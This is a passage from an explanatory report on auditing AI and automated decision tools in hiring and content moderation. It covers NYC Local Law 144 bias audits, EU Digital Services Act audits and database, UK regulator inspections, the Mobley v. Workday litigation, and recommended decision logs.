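| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 training operations and a wide range of abilities | The developer, but only above 10^25 operations | Summary of training data | Yes, through training computation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Listed uses such as hiring and credit | The provider | Entry in an EU database | Not for the main duties |
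| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | No explicit duty | Nothing, but the person can ask for an explanation | No |
| Digital Services Act | Moderating other people's content | The service; also an outside auditor for the largest platforms | Accuracy and error rate; audit reports for the largest platforms | No, but the service's size does |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Tool that substantially assists or replaces judgement in hiring or promotion | An independent auditor | Summary of the bias audit | No |
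| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Tool that materially influences a consequential decision | No general duty | Nothing, but people affected get notice | No |
| California privacy rules (automated decisions from January 2027) | Tool that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | The business must assess the risks | Nothing, but people get notice and the agency gets a summary | No |
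| California employment rules | Automated tool in an employment decision | No duty, but tests count as evidence | Nothing | No |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | A bank's use of models | The bank, on a non-binding basis | Nothing | No, but the bank's size does |

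## Who audits these models and what audits have found

Most of these laws leave testing to the people who build, sell or use a model, rather than to outside inspectors. Each of them has only part of the information needed for a good test.

### From the uploader to the applicant

Suppose a graduate student uploads a free encoder with 100 million parameters that sorts job adverts by occupation. A consultant fine-tunes it on a recruitment agency's past decisions to predict who gets an interview. A software company builds this version into a screening product and sells it to 300 employers. The agency's recruiters rejected most applicants with a work gap of more than a year, and the model has learned to do the same. This fault mainly hurts parents, carers and people who have been ill.

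The student has the original training data and code, but the fault doesn't exist yet, and nobody pays the student to keep testing. According to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, 16 of the 50 most downloaded publishers were individuals, and only six of them released a new model in 2025.

The consultant has the best chance of finding the fault because they have the agency's decisions. But a test against those decisions would count every rejection of someone with a gap as correct. To find the fault, the consultant would have to pay other recruiters to judge some of the applications again.

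Only the software company could see that the same applicants fail at many employers. But its contracts may give the employers control of the applicants' data, and it may never learn who got the job. It also has a legal reason not to check, since a bad test result could become evidence against it.

An employer knows its applicants and its threshold, but it can't see the training data. It could check the model's rejections by interviewing a random sample of the rejected applicants, but this would use up some of the time the product was meant to save. It is also becoming harder for employers to blame the software. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

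A rejected applicant may not know that software scored the application, and one person's results can't show a pattern. If an employment gap cuts the chance of an interview from 10% to 5%, a researcher would have to send about 430 applications with a gap and 430 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent bias audit and post the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for those results about five months after the law took effect. Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted the required notice to applicants.

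The low figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that their tool didn't influence decisions enough to count. An outsider can't tell which case applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the posted audits reported selection-rate ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them. Suppose 200 employers use a tool, and at half of them the ratio is below 0.8. If 40% of the employers with good ratios publish and only 5% of those with bad ones do, the public sees 40 good audits and 5 bad ones. Not publishing can also be cheaper. Wright and colleagues calculated that the fines could reach at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

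More audits appeared later. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 that were public by November 2024. Even an honest audit can mislead, because the city's rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
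| Employer B | 400 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.25 |
| Combined | 900 of 2,000 | 850 of 2,000 | 0.94 |

Both employers could post the combined 0.94, although a woman who applied to employer A had a much lower chance than a man.

The ratio of selection rates is also unreliable when one group is small. If an employer selects 10 of 40 applicants from one group and 120 of 400 from another, the ratio is 0.83, but the true ratio could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 1.5. The law requires the ratio but not a margin of error.

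Most employers rent their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for a company that built software for these audits, also name the reliability of the data and the choice of demographic groups among the issues that need attention.

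### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The reviewers found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

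The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so neither figure covers employers that had published none.

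The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to find out why so few people complain, to search for violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

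The department has since gained a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, though much of its recent work concerns prices and subscriptions. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

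### Moderation audits and the EU's database

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo yearly audits of "compliance". The platform chooses and pays the auditor, who gives a positive opinion, a positive one with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to say what it will change or why it won't. The first reports came out in late 2024.

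A platform can receive a positive opinion even if its filters make many mistakes, because the Act requires it to report an error rate but sets no maximum. A platform can also define errors in a way that makes its rate look low. Suppose the news site counted a removal as an error only if the writer appealed and won. If 2% of the writers of the 24,750 wrongly removed comments appealed and all of them won, the site would report 495 errors among its 69,750 removals, or 0.7% instead of 35.5%. To discover the difference, an auditor would have to have people judge a random sample of the removed comments again.

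Platforms must also send the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public EU database, which records whether software found the content and whether software made the decision. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues compared all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all at X. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million records from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure gives platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose.

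The database doesn't contain the removed posts, so researchers can count automated removals but can't check whether they were right. Since October 2025, researchers who pass a vetting process can request internal data from the largest platforms, which may eventually allow such checks if the platforms cooperate. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

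### The UK regulator's inspections of recruitment tools

A regulator can examine more than a researcher who works from public data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited several developers and providers of AI recruitment tools and reported the results in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred gender and ethnicity from a candidate's name instead of asking for them. Some tools collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely.

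The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or in part. It also warned that being better than random does not make a tool accurate enough to be fair. If the software guessed something about an applicant from their name, it would be hard for outsiders to discover, because applicants never see the field where the software stores the guess.

These audits covered only companies that agreed to them, and companies with the worst tools had the most reason to decline, so the findings probably make the industry look better than it is. The regulator checked compliance with data protection law and did not publish an error rate for each product.

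### What *Mobley v. Workday* has brought to light

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that it would not show an auditor. Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American maker of personnel software, in 2023. He and the other plaintiffs allege that its screening tools are more likely to reject applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. They are suing Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 the court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

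On 16 May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue the age claim together. Workday had argued that its tools affect applicants differently at each employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the court rejected this argument at that stage, because all the applicants claimed the same injury, the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms.

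Private lawsuits have become more important because the federal government is pulling back from such cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that an executive order in April 2025 told the federal agency that handles employment discrimination to stop relying on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason.

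Collecting the evidence has been slow. The court ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on its AI features, HR Dive reported. The plaintiffs received a customer list in October 2025. By January 2026 they had not subpoenaed any third parties, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). The order described evidence that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

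A ruling on 29 May 2026 showed how the evidence can fall between vendor and employer. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, summarise three parts of it:

- Workday can keep its bias-testing data secret, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. A public fact sheet says that Workday tests for bias, but the court held that mentioning the tests did not end their protection.
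- Workday doesn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it has no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.
- Workday must produce official reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

The protection has limits. Workday still had to hand over the historical data behind its bias audits, according to PYMNTS, citing an analysis by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate contracts that give them their own applicants' scores and the results of any bias tests. This information would also help an auditor. But Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run their bias tests under the direction of lawyers, which would keep the results from outsiders.

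Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company as calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says two different companies built the three disputed features and each customer configures them. Mills gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

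Workday has a point about configuration, because a biased score does little harm at an employer that ignores it. So do the plaintiffs, because a fault in a shared model would affect every employer that relies on it. Separating the effect of the model from that of the configuration requires each applicant's score and each employer's settings at the time. Applicants have neither, but to belong to the age-discrimination group they must still show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.

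### How quickly academics tested Jev

Outsiders can work much faster when anyone can buy access to a model. About two weeks after Jev launched, Deußer and colleagues were consulting its documentation for their evaluation, and they knew of no earlier systematic test on public benchmarks. Their main run took five and a quarter hours.

The researchers recorded the exact version and published their code and every response, so anyone can send the same requests to a later version and compare. They didn't need TypeSafe's permission or an employer's data. But public benchmarks don't show how a particular customer words its questions or sets its thresholds. To test a résumé screen the same way, an academic would have to send fake applications to real employers.

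### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Low; works for the company it tests | Best; can see data, scores, thresholds and code | Can block a release if managers agree |
| Paid external auditor | Moderate; the company usually chooses and pays | Whatever the contract and the vendor allow | Little; can give a bad opinion |
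| Regulator | High, but depends on politics and budget | Can usually demand records | Strongest; can order changes or impose fines |
| Academics | High, unless the company funds the work | Usually only public data or paid access | None directly; can publish |

Auditors can sometimes get better access by giving up some independence. The hiring company pymetrics, which assessed applicants with computer games, paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its software. The researchers examined the source code and confirmed that the company applied the four-fifths rule as it said it did. Four of the resulting 2021 paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The audit was more thorough than an outsider's could have been, but a sceptical applicant might reasonably want an independent audit as well.

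### Whether audits reassure more than they correct

Critics say that a narrow audit can serve mainly as advertising. In January 2021, HireVue, which sells video-interview software, announced that an outside audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The audit covered only its ready-made assessments for early-career jobs. Audits under Local Law 144 can also mislead, because an applicant who sees "independent bias audit" on a website may assume that the tool passed, even though the law sets no passing score.

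Defenders of audits can point to some that led to improvements. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for recognising gender from photos of faces. All three companies released new versions within seven months. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon, which the first audit had not included, had an error rate of 31% for that group. This is good evidence that publishing audit results pushes companies to improve their models, although the companies may have tuned their models to photos like those in the test, and nobody had measured Amazon's earlier rate for comparison.

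The difference probably comes from who chooses the auditor and what gets published. A 2013 paper by Esther Duflo and colleagues supports this with an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

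The effect may be smaller for hiring tools, because fairness is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. But a city could copy the design cheaply, and it would stop employers from picking lenient auditors. New York's system probably does more to reassure people than to correct bias, because employers with bad results can choose not to disclose them.

### Dividing the work

Each party should test what it can see best. The uploader and the fine-tuner should disclose known faults and publish the sources of their data and labels. The vendor should compare results across its customers and give each customer its own scores. The deployer should run the tests described earlier and tell people when a model has been used to make a decision about them. A regulator should choose some deployers at random and demand their records, whether or not anyone has complained. If it checked 100 employers and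 found violations at 30, it could estimate that the overall violation rate was between about 21% and 39%. Wright and colleagues had no way to measure this rate.

All of this depends on records that the deployer has to keep from the first day:

- **Decision logs.** For every case, including those the model let through, the log should give the time, score, model version and action. At 200 bytes each, the comment filter's 5 million decisions take up one gigabyte a day. The full texts are more sensitive, so the site could keep them for a random 1% and for every case under appeal.
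- **Thresholds and their dates.** The record should also say who changed a threshold and why.
- **Version history.** The site should date every change to the model, prompt, cleaning steps and server software.
- **Test sets and results.** An auditor needs the labelled cases, the labellers' instructions and the failed tests as well as the successful ones. If lawyers direct some of the tests, the company should run a separate set that it is willing to show.
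- **Appeals.** The site should record how many people appealed, how many won and how long they waited.

Suppose a reader complains in May about a comment that the filter removed on 3 March. The log records a score of 0.84, and the threshold record shows that an engineer had lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 two days earlier. The auditor can then find every comment removed since the change with a score between 0.8 and 0.9, and have people judge a random 500 of them, which takes less than three hours. If most of the 500 are harmless, the site can raise the threshold again and restore the other comments in that range.
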